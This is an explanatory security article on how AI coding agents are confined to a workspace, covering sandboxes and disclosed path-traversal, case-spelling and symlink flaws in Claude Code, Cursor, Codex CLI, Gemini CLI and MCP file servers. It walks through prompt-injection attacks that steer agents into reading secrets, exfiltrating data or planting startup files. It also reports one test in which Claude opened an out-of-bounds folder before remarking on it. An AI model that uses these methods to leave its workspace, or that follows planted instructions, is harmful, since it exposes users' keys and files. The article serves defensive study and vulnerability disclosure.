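# Path traversal, symlink and sandbox-boundary escapes in AI coding agents

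## How a coding agent is confined to a project folder

An AI coding agent is a program in which a language model reads files, edits them and runs commands to do software work. Many developers run one on their own machine, inside the project's folder. This folder and its subfolders are the workspace, and the agent's makers intend it to stay there. It may change the project's source code, but it should not open the user's private keys or rewrite files elsewhere on the disk without permission. During 2025 and 2026, security researchers disclosed flaws that broke this limit in several widely used agents. Many of the bugs are familiar kinds, such as an incorrect comparison of two file paths or an unchecked symbolic link. The new element is that a language model picks the paths, and strangers can influence its choices.

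Four products come up most often. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI run in a terminal, while Cursor is a code editor with a built-in agent. According to Google's *Gemini Code Assist consumer accounts*, Gemini CLI stopped serving personal accounts on June 18, 2026, and those users can move to a successor, Antigravity CLI. Business subscriptions continue.

### From the prompt to the disk

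Suppose a developer, Ana, starts an agent in the folder `/home/ana/shop` and asks it to fix a rounding error in the shopping cart. The agent program sends her request to the model with a list of tools. The model cannot access the disk directly. It returns text, which can include tool calls that give a tool's name and arguments. Google's *File system tools reference* shows that Gemini CLI's reading tool takes a `file_path`, and its writing tool takes a `file_path` and the new `content`. The program either runs the call or rejects it. If it runs the call, it sends the tool's output back to the model, which may respond with another call, a loop described in Google's *Gemini CLI tools*. The `file_path` in each call is a string that the model generated from the text in its context.

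Claude Code checks deny rules first, then rules that force a prompt, then allow rules, and applies the first match, according to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*. Some calls, such as Anthropic's example of reading a file inside the working directories, need no rule. In the standard mode, an edit triggers an approval prompt, which asks the user to allow the action. Gemini CLI works in much the same way, and according to Google's *Tools reference*, it shows the user the proposed change or the exact command before they confirm.

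The program applies these rules whatever the model outputs. Instructions in the prompt or in a project notes file can change what the model attempts, but not what the program permits. An attacker who controls the model's output therefore still needs a faulty check, an overly permissive setting or a user who carelessly approves an action.

People who confirm prompts all day pay less attention to what they approve, a problem Anthropic's *Sandboxing* calls approval fatigue. Vendors have responded with modes that prompt less. In Auto-review, Cursor's recommended mode since May 2026, a small classifier model judges whether calls that cannot run in the sandbox look safe. Cursor's *Agent Security* describes such modes as best-effort guardrails, not a hard security boundary. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* makes the same point about Claude Code's automatic mode, whose classifier reviews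 individual actions but provides no isolation. With fewer prompts, security depends more on the mechanisms that enforce the boundary.

### Checks in the program and limits in the operating system

That machinery comes in two kinds. The first is a containment check, a test in the agent's own code that decides whether a path requested by a file tool lies inside an allowed folder. A file tool is a function built into the agent that reads or edits files directly, without a shell command. It runs with the user's rights, so the operating system will let it open any file that Ana could open herself. If the containment check gives the wrong answer, there may be no other safeguard to catch the mistake.

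This kind of check is unreliable for shell commands, because the text of a command seldom reveals every file it will open. According to Anthropic's permission documentation, a deny rule, the user setting that forbids the agent to touch named files, covers the file tools and a few recognised commands such as `cat` and `sed`, but not a Python script that opens the file itself. Freitag, a developer who blogged about Claude Code's permissions, was surprised when a shell command read a key file outside the working directory without a prompt.

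Vendors confine shell commands with a sandbox, which limits what a process may read, write or contact. The operating system, a container or a virtual machine enforces these limits. The kernel, the core of the operating system, checks each attempt to open a file as it happens, however the command is worded, and the same limits apply to every process the command starts.

On macOS, the agent runs commands through `sandbox-exec`, a utility that uses the built-in Seatbelt sandbox to enforce a profile of permitted operations. Linux has several mechanisms, which vendors combine differently. Bubblewrap starts a command with its own view of the file system, in which only chosen folders are writable. Landlock lets a process restrict its own file access, and that of its descendants, to a list of paths. Seccomp filters the requests a process may make to the kernel, and Codex CLI has used it to cut off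 the network. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis*, found that Codex CLI used Landlock and seccomp; by May 2026, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* listed bubblewrap and seccomp as the Linux default. Cursor's sandbox uses Landlock and falls back to bubblewrap, and Claude Code's uses bubblewrap.

A container goes further by giving the whole agent a separate file system, into which the user mounts the project folder. The container still shares the host's kernel, unlike a virtual machine, which has its own.

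In all of these, the kernel enforces a list of folders that the agent's code chooses. A writable root is a folder under which the sandbox allows writing, and if the agent's code chooses the wrong one, the enforcement is worthless. Codex CLI, for example, previously accepted a working directory supplied by the model as a writable root.

Products divide the work between the two kinds of enforcement differently. Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands. Anthropic says it does not cover the file tools, hooks (commands in the agent's settings that run automatically at a set event) or local MCP servers (programs that offer tools or data to an agent through the Model Context Protocol). Hooks and MCP servers run with the user's full access. A deny rule on reading a secret file is also added to the sandbox's configuration, so it covers both the Read tool and shell commands, but a file blocked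 only in the sandbox settings remains open to the Read tool. A University of Vermont guide presents the two controls side by side, presumably because people confuse them. The code editor Zed has a similar split, with an operating-system sandbox for terminal commands and permissions for most other tools.

The boundary is wider in Codex CLI, where it applies to built-in file operations as well as the commands the agent starts, according to OpenAI's *Sandbox*. Gemini CLI can run its entire process, including its file tools, in a container. Anthropic offers a separate package, the sandbox runtime, that does this for Claude Code.

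Each product also has ways to loosen its sandbox, since some legitimate commands fail inside it. Claude Code may retry a blocked command outside the sandbox. In standard mode, it asks the user first unless an allow rule already matches the command. Cursor sends the rerun to its classifier. Gemini CLI shows what Google calls a sandbox expansion request, which lists the extra permissions needed for that run. If Claude Code's sandbox cannot start because a component is missing, commands run unsandboxed by default. The user has to change a setting to make it fail closed, which means refusing to act when a protection is unavailable.

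### What the four products confine by default

The table lists the standard settings on macOS and Linux as the vendors documented them between May and November 2026. "Anything" means anything the user's account can read.

| Product | Sandbox for shell commands | Reading | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Off until the user enables it | File tools: free inside the starting folder, prompt outside it. Sandboxed commands: anything except denied folders | File tools: prompt. Sandboxed commands: working directory, a per-user temporary folder, folders the user has added |
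| Codex CLI | On | Anything, unless a permission profile denies it | Workspace and temporary folders such as `/tmp`; `.git`, `.agents` and `.codex` stay read-only; prompt for edits elsewhere |
| Cursor | On where the command can run inside it | Anything, except files the user has hidden from the agent | Workspace and temporary folders; prompt for configuration files and for files outside the workspace |
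| Gemini CLI | Off until the user enables it | File tools: the root folder. Commands under the default macOS profile: broad access | File tools: the root folder, with a prompt. Commands under the default macOS profile: the project folder |

The row for Claude Code describes its Manual mode, in which Anthropic says the boundary around the starting folder "is a permission prompt". For Gemini CLI, Google's *Gemini CLI settings (`/settings` command)* lists sandboxing of individual tools as off by default, and *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI* describes the macOS profile. Codex CLI's defaults vary with the folder. OpenAI recommends the writable mode for folders under version control and a read-only mode for others. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes the newer profiles, which combine file and network rules under one name. Cursor's pages do not quite agree. *Agent Security* says terminal commands wait for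 approval by default, while *Run Modes* says the recommended default since version 3.6 is Auto-review, which runs many of them in the sandbox without asking.

The sandboxes restrict writing far more tightly than reading, probably in part because compilers and package managers need libraries and certificates from all over the system. Cursor added a stricter reading mode only on October 1, 2026, and even that mode must allow a list of system paths so that common tools still run. Because sandboxed commands can read so broadly, one may well be able to open Ana's private keys, leaving the network limits to keep them on the machine. Codex CLI blocks network access by default, and Cursor limits it to a list of domains. Gemini CLI's default macOS profile allows both broad reads and open network access, a combination Anthropic warns against in its documentation because a command could then send stolen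 files off the machine.

### Paths, ".." and symbolic links

Every containment check has to work out where a path leads, and the same file can have many paths. Ana's home folder might look like this:

```
/home/ana/
├── .ssh/
│   └── id_ed25519          (a private key)
├── private/
│   └── accounts.txt
├── shop/                   (the workspace)
│   ├── src/
│   │   └── cart.py
│   └── notes -> /home/ana/private
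└── shop-old/
```

An absolute path starts from the top of the file system, such as `/home/ana/shop/src/cart.py`. A relative path starts from the working directory, the folder in which a particular command runs. The relative path to the same file is `src/cart.py` if the working directory is `/home/ana/shop`, and `cart.py` if it is `/home/ana/shop/src`. The working directory can differ from the session root, the folder in which Ana started the agent.

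In a path, two dots mean the parent folder. From the workspace, `../private/accounts.txt` leads up to `/home/ana` and then down into `private`. The unsimplified absolute path is `/home/ana/shop/../private/accounts.txt`, which begins with the workspace's path even though the file is outside the workspace.

`notes` is a symbolic link, or symlink, a file system entry that redirects any program opening it to another path. The path `notes/accounts.txt` contains no `..`, and its absolute form, `/home/ana/shop/notes/accounts.txt`, appears to be inside the workspace, but opening it opens the file in `private`. Symlinks also change the meaning of `..`. Simplifying `notes/..` as text gives the workspace, but the kernel follows the link before going up a level, so it arrives at `/home/ana`.

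The canonical path is the absolute path left after resolving every "..", "." and symbolic link. For `notes/accounts.txt` it is `/home/ana/private/accounts.txt`, which is outside the workspace. A sound check compares the canonical paths of the request and the allowed folder, one folder name at a time. An early version of Claude Code only tested whether the requested path began with the same string as the allowed folder's path, a flaw that would have let `shop-old` pass as part of `shop`.

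The path of the allowed folder must also be resolved. On macOS, `/tmp` is a symlink to `/private/tmp`. Seatbelt checks resolved paths, so Anthropic tells users of its sandbox runtime to grant access to `/private/tmp`. Projects often contain legitimate symlinks, so refusing them all would break ordinary work. According to its documentation, Claude Code checks both the link and its target. An allow rule applies only if both match, and a deny rule applies if either does. For example, if the project folder is allowed and `~/.ssh` in the user's home folder is denied, Claude Code blocks a link from the project to a private key in `~/.ssh`.

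### The attacker's position

The attacker in these cases controls text or files that the agent will read, but has no account on Ana's machine and no access to her keyboard. A cloned repository can contain both, since Git stores symbolic links and settings files along with source code. The agent runs with Ana's privileges. Beber notes in *InversePrompt*, a report for the security company Cymulate, that Claude Code can do most of what its user can, depending on approvals and settings.

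Prompt injection is text planted in material the agent reads, which the model follows as if it were an instruction from the user. In *DuneSlide*, an account of two Cursor flaws, Ravia (2026), the head of Cato AI Labs, describes a user making an innocent request that leads the agent to fetch a web search result or an MCP server response containing the planted text. The attacker can then steer the arguments of tool calls. Ravia observes that in most software a remote attacker cannot choose a command's working directory or create a symlink on the victim's disk. Both become possible through an agent, so code that nobody had thought of as exposed has to withstand hostile input.

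Vendors have not always accepted this account of the threat. Ravia reported the two flaws on February 19, 2026, and Cursor rejected the reports four days later, saying its threat model did not cover misuse of MCP servers. After an escalation on February 26, Cursor's security team reopened the reports, and version 3.0, released on April 2, included the fixes. The initial rejection is hard to defend, because a boundary that holds only while the model receives benign text does not protect against an attack, and Cursor's own security page lists prompt injection as a reason for its guardrails. The page also lists hallucination, which can lead a model to produce a bad path without an attacker.

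### How a file write becomes code execution

Reading files outside the workspace exposes secrets, but writing there is often worse because a computer runs many files automatically. A shell startup file such as `~/.zshrc` holds commands that run whenever the user opens a terminal. On macOS, files in `~/Library/LaunchAgents` specify programs that start at login. Ravia names both among the targets for an attacker who can write outside the project. SSH, the standard tool for logging in to remote machines, keeps a list of the public keys that may log in to an account. If the machine accepts SSH connections, an attacker who adds a key to that list can log in to the account. An attacker can also replace a program in a folder that the shell searches for commands, and the replacement runs the next time somebody types the program's name.

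The sandbox limits only the process that writes the file and that process's descendants. The terminal Ana opens the next morning runs outside the sandbox, so the planted commands run with all her permissions. An attacker who can place one short file may therefore not need to exploit another flaw.

Some files inside the workspace can also cause code to run outside the sandbox. Git hooks are scripts that Git runs at events such as a commit, and editors keep lists of tasks they can start. Docker's *Workspace trust* notes that an agent in one of its sandboxes can still change both, and advises treating the files it leaves behind like those from an untrusted contributor. This is why Codex CLI keeps `.git` read-only and Cursor protects `.git/hooks` and `.vscode`, even though they are inside the project. Some of the agent's own settings files carry the same risk, because a hook planted there runs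 outside the sandbox in a later session.

### How the flaws are catalogued

A disclosed flaw usually receives a CVE, a public identifier made of a year and a number. CVE-2025-54794 is the Claude Code comparison error that Beber reported. CVSS, the common severity scale, runs from 0 to 10, with scores from 7.0 counted as high and from 9.0 as critical. That flaw scores 7.7 in Beber's report, and the two Cursor flaws each score 9.8 in Ravia's. The scores depend on judgements that are hard to apply to agents, such as whether an attack needs the user to do something. Ravia counts an everyday prompt as no interaction, which raises the score, but another assessor might count it as interaction. Versions 3.1 and 4.0 of the scale also use different formulas, so one flaw can have two scores.

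A CWE number identifies a type of mistake that can occur in any product. CWE-22 is path traversal, where a program fails to keep a path inside its intended folder. CWE-59 is link following, where a program opens a file without checking where a link leads, and CWE-61 is the narrower entry for symbolic links on Unix systems. The numbers are not always used consistently across advisories, because a single faulty containment check can let through a "..", a symlink or a folder with a similar name.

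## Containment tests that compare path text

A containment check that only compares text can be as short as this:

```
function is_inside(requested, root):
    a = make_absolute(requested)
    b = make_absolute(root)
    return a starts with b
```

`make_absolute` stands for a library function such as `path.resolve` in Node.js or `os.path.abspath` in Python. It puts the working directory in front of a relative path, then removes every "." and ".." component by editing the text, without checking the disk. The last line compares the strings character by character and returns true if `a` begins with all of `b`.

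Suppose Ana has another project in `/home/ana/app` and an older copy of it in `/home/ana/app-old`, where the settings file still holds a database password. She starts an agent in `app`, which makes that folder the root.

| Path in the tool call | Absolute form | Result of the check | Inside the root? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `src/main.py` | `/home/ana/app/src/main.py` | Allowed | Yes |
| `../private/accounts.txt` | `/home/ana/private/accounts.txt` | Refused | No |
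| `../app-old/settings.ini` | `/home/ana/app-old/settings.ini` | Allowed | No |

Making the path absolute blocks the request for `accounts.txt`, whose unsimplified path would have begun with the root's text. The same step leaves no ".." in the request for `settings.ini`, but the resulting path still begins with `/home/ana/app`, so it passes the check. The comparison stops before the next character, which would be a slash if `app` were the whole folder name. Writing the root with a trailing slash in the settings does not help, because both library functions strip it.

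The error exposes only neighbouring directories whose names begin with the project directory's name. If the project is in `app`, the check accepts `app-old`, `app2` and `application` but still rejects the keys in `~/.ssh`. The harm depends on what else is on the disk, but developers do keep backups and second checkouts beside a project under names like these, and old copies may contain passwords that nobody removed.

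### The same test in two Anthropic products

Anthropic's Filesystem MCP server gives a model tools to read, write and list files. The user names the allowed folders when starting the server. Beber's *EscapeRoute* reproduces the server's check, which accepted any path that began with the text of an allowed folder's path. When the allowed folder was `/private/tmp/allow_dir`, the server also opened `/private/tmp/allow_dir_sensitive_credentials`, a separate folder beside it. An attacker does not have to guess an allowed folder's name, because the server has a tool that lists them. Beber began by asking Claude for that list.

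In a later test, Claude noticed that a folder did not match the list and commented that this might be a security vulnerability, but only after it had opened the folder.

Beber found the flaw, CVE-2025-53110, and reported it on March 30, 2025. Anthropic acknowledged the report on May 1 and released a patch on July 1, which also fixed CVE-2025-53109, a flaw in how the server handled symbolic links. Miggo's *CVE-2025-53110*, an analysis of the patch, describes a new function that requires a path separator after the allowed folder's name. Beber gives 0.6.3 as the first safe release in the older version numbering, while GCVE's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, gives 0.6.4. Both treat 2025.7.1 as safe.

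Beber then looked for the same mistakes in Claude Code, reasoning that one company's products might share designs or even developers. Claude Code is not open source, and Anthropic ships it as JavaScript that is hard to read. Geoffrey Huntley, a developer, had already published a readable snapshot, but Beber recovered the code independently, unpacking it with WebCrack and asking Claude, inside the Cursor editor, what the parts did. The containment check was a one-line function named `ww`. It made the requested path and the working directory absolute and called `startsWith`, as in the pseudocode above.

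This second flaw, CVE-2025-54794, became public on August 4, 2025. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-54794* (2025), an attack requires a folder whose path begins with the working directory's path, or the ability to create one. The attacker must also be able to get untrusted text into Claude Code's context.

An attacker can easily supply the untrusted text through a cloned repository or a web page. The matching folder is harder to supply, because cloning a repository creates files only under the repository's own folder, so a malicious project cannot create a folder beside itself. The attacker needs a suitable folder to exist already, some access to the machine, or an agent with permission to create folders outside the project. A new folder also holds no secrets, so it is useful only if it contains a symbolic link. Beber says this combination can open arbitrary files.

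Version 0.2.111 fixed the flaw. By the time of the advisory, Anthropic had forced everyone on versions before 1.0.24 to update, so current users were no longer exposed.

The flaw's severity scores differ more than the facts justify. GitHub, which issued the CVE, scored it 7.7 on version 4.0 of the CVSS scale, according to *CVE-2025-54794* (2025), the entry in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD). GitLab lists a critical score of 9.1 on version 3.1. GitHub used a field for conditions that must already hold on the target, which version 3.1 lacks. The rating GitLab lists is based on a simple attack that needs nothing from the user. The lower score seems more accurate, given how much depends on the neighbouring folder. The Filesystem server's flaw has a score of 7.3 on version 4.0.

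There is no sign that anyone used either flaw against real users, but the official evidence is thin. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, adds a note on exploitation to many CVE records. For the Filesystem server, GCVE shows the note as "none", time-stamped 36 minutes after publication. For Claude Code, GCVE's *CVE-2025-54794* (2025) also shows "none", in a record last updated about 14 hours after publication. Notes made that early cannot cover later attacks. EPSS, which statistically estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days, is a better indication. In April 2026, its estimate for the Filesystem server was under 0.1 percent.

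### Comparing folders instead of characters

A correct check resolves both paths through the file system, then makes sure that the root's last folder name has really ended:

```
function is_inside(requested, root):
    r = canonical(root)
    t = canonical(requested)      # if either step fails, refuse
    return t == r
        or t starts with (r + separator)
```

Unlike `make_absolute`, `canonical` follows symbolic links. The equality test admits the root folder itself. Any other path must begin with `/home/ana/app/`, so the check rejects `/home/ana/app-old/settings.ini`.

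The same comparison can work on lists of folder names:

```
    R = split r into names        # home, ana, app
    T = split t into names        # home, ana, app-old, settings.ini
    return the first length(R) names of T equal R
```

Comparing paths component by component treats `app` and `app-old` as different names, so there is no separator to forget. Python's built-in method for this is `is_relative_to`. Model Context Protocol's *path_security*, which documents a module in the protocol's Python toolkit, describes a function, `safe_join`, that uses it. The function resolves the root, joins the requested parts to it, resolves the result and raises an error if the result is outside the root. It also rejects any part that is an absolute path, because Python's path-joining operator silently discards the root when the right-hand side is absolute.

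Adding a separator to the root before comparing fails when the root is `/`, because the result is `//` and no normal path begins with that. A third-party server whose code appears on Glama, a directory of MCP servers, handles `/` and the top of a Windows drive separately. Comparing paths as lists of names avoids the problem, which is a good reason to prefer it where the language offers it.

A check can also fail because its steps run in the wrong order. PraisonAI, a system for running teams of agents, simplified a path before searching it for "..". Simplifying an absolute path removes every "..", so the search found nothing even when the original path had climbed out of a folder. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-464*, an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, calls this a complete bypass and recommends searching before simplifying. That fix is weak on its own, because the absolute path of a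 private key contains no ".." and only a comparison with a root can reject it. Searching for ".." anywhere in the text also rejects harmless names, such as `1.0..2.0`, which the Python toolkit's documentation gives as an example of a name that should pass.

PraisonAI also had a check that compared paths with the workspace, but it used `os.path.abspath` instead of `os.path.realpath`, the Python function that follows links. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-55540* (2026), published on August 25, a link inside the workspace could therefore point outside it and still pass the check. Version 4.6.51 fixed this.

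Even a sound comparison fails if the program checks one string and opens another. OpenClaw, a personal assistant agent, has a setting that limits its file tools to the workspace. According to GCVE's *GHSA-27CR-4P5M-74RJ* (2026), some tools checked an absolute path with an `@` in front of it before reducing it to canonical form, but the code that later handled the path treated the `@` differently, so some reads could reach files outside the workspace. The problem affected only users who had turned on non-default settings for more protection.

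The simplest precaution is to open the exact path that passed the check. Callers of `safe_join` can do this because it returns the resolved path. However, another process could still replace a folder with a symlink after the check and before the file opens. Opening files relative to a descriptor for a folder the program already has open can close that gap.

### New cases in 2026

The prefix test appeared again in Anthropic's code in 2026, this time in its TypeScript SDK, a library for building applications on Claude. The SDK includes a memory tool that keeps the model's notes in a local folder. OSV's *CVE-2026-34451* describes a check that compared model-supplied paths with the root folder's path but left off the separator at the end of the root. A prompt-injected model could therefore read and write in a neighbouring folder whose name began with the memory folder's name. The flaw was present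 from version 0.79.0 until 0.81.0 fixed it.

OSV's *GHSA-5474-4w2j-mq4c* (2026) gives the memory tool's flaw a CVSS 3.1 score of 5.4, while GitLab's entry for an almost identical mistake in Claude Code gives 9.1 on the same version. The memory tool's raters judged the attack complex and the damage low, whereas the raters of the Claude Code flaw judged the attack simple and the damage high. The files near a memory folder may well be less interesting to an attacker than those near a project folder. Still, a reader who saw only the scores would think the two flaws quite different.

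Claude Code made the same mistake with web addresses. Siddhant Kalgutkar noticed that the agent asked before fetching pages from most sites but not from a few, such as Python's documentation. In Praetorian's *The Security Horizon of Agentic AI*, Kalgutkar traces this to a built-in list of approved domains, which the program checked with `startsWith`. The error is worse with domain names than with paths because an attacker doesn't need a neighbouring directory that happens to share the approved prefix. The owner of a domain can put any text in front of it, and so can create a host whose name begins with an approved one. Kalgutkar set up such a host and a repository with malicious instructions, and Claude Code sent data from the test machine to the host without asking. Anthropic acknowledged the report within a day and fixed the flaw, CVE-2026-24052.

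Outside Anthropic, LargeW (2026), in *Submit #803495*, reported the test in an MCP file server by the developer geekgod382. A single function, which made a path absolute and called `startswith`, checked paths for reading, writing, moving, copying and deleting. The server's default root is the user's home folder, which puts neighbouring folders such as `/home/alice_backup` at risk, and perhaps other people's home folders, though the operating system's permissions would often still apply to those. According to *filesystem-mcp-server Path Traversal Bypass Fix Analysis*, the flaw is CVE-2026-7400, with a score of 7.3, and the developer has fixed it.

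Network-AI, a package for running agents, made the error in its lists of both allowed and blocked paths. A loose match in the allowed list opens neighbouring folders, while one in the blocked list only blocks too much. Corgea's *AgentRuntime sandbox path-prefix checks allow file access outside the configured base directory* reproduces the advisory for CVE-2026-58481, which confirms that an agent could read and list files outside the root. Writes were possible only if the application around the package approved them automatically or called the writing function directly. In version 5.12.2, a path matches in either list only if it equals the root or starts with the root plus a separator.

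Kalgutkar suspects that AI-written code explains some of the repetition, because an assistant can copy one bad habit across a whole codebase. That could be true, but nobody has shown that a model wrote any of these checks. A more ordinary explanation is that the prefix test gives the right answer for every path a programmer is likely to try. It accepts files in the project and rejects `../`, so the error shows up only when a test includes a neighbouring folder with a similar name. Network-AI's repaired version passes 3,269 tests, and evidently none of the earlier ones had covered that case. CleverThis' *fix(security): replace startswith sandbox check with Path.relative_to() in validate_path* (2026), a code change of April 17, corrects the same error in another set of agent file tools and adds tests for a neighbouring folder.

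### Several spellings for one file

Comparing whole names is still a text comparison, and file systems have different rules for which spellings count as the same name. `App` and `app` are two folders on a typical Linux disk but the same folder on macOS and Windows in their default configuration.

Cursor's check for protected files had a flaw of this kind. Cursor asked the user before the agent changed certain configuration files inside the workspace, including `.cursor/mcp.json`, which registers MCP servers. Cursor can start these servers as programs, so a planted entry can run an attacker's code. Brett Gustafson, a researcher at the AI security company Lakera, found that the check looked for the exact lower-case spelling. If a tool call used capitals in the file's name, Cursor treated it as an ordinary new file and skipped the approval prompt, but macOS or Windows wrote to the protected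 file. An extra `./` in the middle of the path had the same effect. Cursor 1.7 simplifies paths before comparing them and ignores case.

The flaw is CVE-2025-59944, published on October 3, 2025. MITRE's *CVE-2025-59944* (2025), the official record, lists versions up to 1.6.23 as affected and includes GitHub's severity score of 8.1. Aqua Security's *CVE-2025-59944* (2025) shows the National Vulnerability Database's score of 9.8. Unlike the database, GitHub rated the attack as complex and dependent on user action. CISA again recorded exploitation as "none", 27 minutes after publication.

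Cursor's command-line agent had a similar problem with its settings file, `.cursor/cli.json`. MITRE's *CVE-2025-61593* (2025), dated the same day, lists version 1.7 and earlier as affected. Cursor had written a fix by then but had not yet released it.

Unrecognised path spellings are more dangerous in a protected-name check than in a containment check. A containment check that fails to recognise an odd spelling of the workspace refuses a legitimate request and the user complains, but a protected-name check that misses an odd spelling lets the write through without a prompt. Protected-name checks can therefore safely ignore case everywhere, since the worst result is an unnecessary question. A containment check that ignored case on Linux, however, would treat `/home/ana/App` as part of `/home/ana/app`, which recreates the neighbour problem. Canonical paths can still differ in case. The standard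 `fs.realpath` function in Node.js, for example, does not convert case on case-insensitive file systems.

Unicode allows similar mismatches. A program can store "é" as one character or as a plain "e" followed by a combining accent. The two forms look identical but differ as text. Apple's file system treats them as the same name, while common Linux file systems treat them as different names. The Cursor advisories do not mention this, and names like `.cursor` have no accents. The mismatch is more likely to affect a containment check on a workspace called `café`, which would usually refuse access by mistake.

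Windows allows still more ways to write the same path. A month after the case-sensitivity flaw, NVD's *CVE-2025-64108* (2025) described another way around Cursor's protected-file check, using peculiarities of NTFS, the standard Windows file system. The flaw has a score of 8.8 and affected versions up to 1.7.44, so the repair in 1.7 had not covered it. Wiz's *CVE-2025-64108* names two of the peculiarities. Windows can keep a short alias for a long name, such as `PROGRA~1` for `Program Files`. NTFS also lets one file hold several streams of data, and a path that explicitly names the main stream at the end opens the same file as one that doesn't. Cursor 2.0 converts such paths to a standard form before it applies the check.

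Windows also drops dots and spaces from the end of a file name, according to the Python toolkit's documentation, so a check that compares only text can miss a match. A list of special cases is unlikely to be complete. For files that already exist, a program can get each file's identity from the operating system, usually a number for the disk and another for the file, and compare those instead of names. Two spellings of one file then give the same identity, whatever naming rules the file system uses.

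## Symbolic links and paths that cannot be resolved

A symbolic link gives a file a second path, which may look nothing like the first. A check can therefore handle every odd spelling of a path correctly and still approve the wrong file. Suppose Ana's `shop` folder contains a link named `ledger.txt` that points to `/home/ana/private/accounts.txt`. A check that does not follow links tests only the link's own path, which is inside `shop`, and allows the call. A read then opens the accounts file, and a write overwrites it.

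Two MCP file servers checked paths without first resolving symbolic links, and both flaws entered the public databases on January 7, 2026. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-67366* (2026), filesystem-mcp 0.5.8 checked the path before resolving the link, and the Node.js function that then read the file followed the link automatically. GitLab's *CVE-2025-67364* (2026) traces the fault in fast-filesystem-mcp 3.4.0 to `path.resolve`, which, unlike `fs.realpath`, does not follow links.

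Any user can create a symbolic link to any file without having permission on the target, according to notes from the University of Pisa, because the target's own permissions still determine who can open it. This protects users of the same machine from each other. If a stranger puts a link to Ana's private key in a repository, the stranger still cannot read the key, but Ana's agent can read it by following the link.

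The Software Engineering Institute (SEI), which publishes the CERT secure coding rules, suggests that a program opening an existing file should often drop to its user's privileges. This doesn't help with a coding agent, which usually has only the user's privileges already. The attacker wants to use those privileges, so the agent itself has to check the target.

A tool also has to repeat the link check at every new path. A search tool starts from one folder and finds many entries below it, any of which could be a link. In September 2026, Eve, who signs as an automated security researcher, reported that the server *iceener/files-stdio-mcp-server* checks for links in some places but not in others (Eve, 2026). The maintainer had not replied when Eve wrote the report, and Eve withheld the full steps to reproduce the problem.

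Eve also looked at four other file servers. Three, including Anthropic's Filesystem server, which has about 2.8 million downloads a month, guard every entry as they work through a folder. The fourth does not promise to confine the model. Eve concludes that the fault is not systemic. That may be right for the most popular server, but four is a small sample, and the two January cases suggest that the mistake is fairly common among smaller servers.

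### Files that do not exist yet

Resolving every path is a complete fix only for files that already exist. Agents also create files all the time, and a file that does not exist has no canonical path. If Ana asks for tests, the model may call the writing tool with `tests/test_cart.py`, and `fs.realpath` returns an error because that file is not on the disk. A program that refused every path with this error could never create a file, so developers add a fallback for such paths.

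The easiest fallback is to compare the unresolved path. Gemini CLI did this, and it blocked legitimate work. The code change *fix(core): resolve symlinks for non-existent paths during validation* (Adib234, 2026) describes how the agent refused to write a new file in a symlinked folder and reported that the path was not in the workspace.

Suppose `/home/ana/.gemini` is a link to `/data/gemini`, and the agent wants to save a new plan there:

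1. The program has already resolved its own temporary folder to `/data/gemini/tmp`.
2. It tries to resolve `/home/ana/.gemini/tmp/plan.md` and fails, because the file does not exist.
3. It falls back to the unresolved path, which does not begin with `/data/gemini/tmp`, and refuses.

The fix, which Google merged on March 9, 2026, goes up the path until it reaches a folder that exists, resolves that folder, and appends the remaining names, which gives `/data/gemini/tmp/plan.md`. Google's automated code review was favorable to the approach but warned that a similar problem remained in the code that manages workspace folders.

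The fallback was too strict here because the link led into an allowed folder. If a link leads out of the workspace, the check wrongly approves a new file reached through the link, because the file's unresolved path begins with the workspace's path.

Resolving the nearest existing folder gives the right answer in both situations if the disk has no entry at all under the missing names, since a name with no entry cannot be a link. But a link can exist while its target is missing, and `fs.realpath` then returns the same "not found" error as for an unused name. Writing to such a dangling link can create a file wherever the link points, instead of at the path given. To tell a dangling link from an unused name, a program has to look up the entry itself as well as its target.

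Unix systems have long offered a second safeguard. Samuel (1994), in *Re*, a message to the Bugtraq security mailing list, quotes Luke Mewburn, who had checked the Solaris and NetBSD manuals and the NetBSD source code. If a program opens a file with the "create" and "exclusive" flags together, the call fails when the last name in the path is a link, even a dangling one. With "create" alone, according to the Pisa notes, the call opens whatever is already there and reports no error. Exclusive creation covers only the last name, so the program still has to resolve the folders above it. It also can't be used to edit an existing file.

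### How the Filesystem server overruled its own refusal

The second flaw that Beber found in Anthropic's Filesystem server, CVE-2025-53109, came from a fallback for new files. Unlike the two servers with the plain fault, this one did resolve links. Beber reproduces the function, `validatePath`, which in simplified form worked like this:

```
function validate(requested):
    a = make_absolute(requested)
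    if a is outside the allowed folders: refuse

    try:
        t = canonical(a)
        if t is outside the allowed folders: raise an error
        return t

    on any error:
        p = canonical(parent folder of a)
        if p is outside the allowed folders: refuse
        return a
```

The last block is there for new files. If nothing exists at the requested path, the server checks the folder that would hold the new file, which is reasonable. However, the block catches every error, and the function raises one itself when a link's target is outside. With `/home/ana/shop` as the allowed folder, a request for `ledger.txt` goes through these steps:

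1. `/home/ana/shop/ledger.txt` is inside the allowed folder as text, so the function continues.
2. The canonical path is `/home/ana/private/accounts.txt`. This is outside, so the function raises an "access denied" error.
3. The error handler catches that error and takes the parent of the link's own path, `/home/ana/shop`.
4. That folder is allowed, so the function returns the link's path, and the file tool follows the link to the accounts file.

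The server reached the correct result at step 2 but then discarded it. If it had used the parent of the target instead of the parent of the link, it would have gotten `/home/ana/private` and refused again.

A link gets past the check only if it is the last part of the path. If `notes` is a link to the `private` folder and the request is for `notes/accounts.txt`, the handler resolves the parent to `/home/ana/private` and refuses the request. A request to list `notes` would pass, because its parent is `shop`. With this code, an attacker who has one link to a folder could list the files in it, but would need a separate link to each file to open it.

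Beber used the flaw to read `/etc/sudoers`, the system file that controls who may act as administrator. In another test, the server wrote a macOS startup file outside its allowed folder, and the file launched the Calculator at the next login. The function may have handled this write differently from the read. Beber describes the startup file as new, and if it did not exist yet, `canonical` would have failed because the link's target was missing. The handler would then have approved the link's parent without overriding an earlier refusal.

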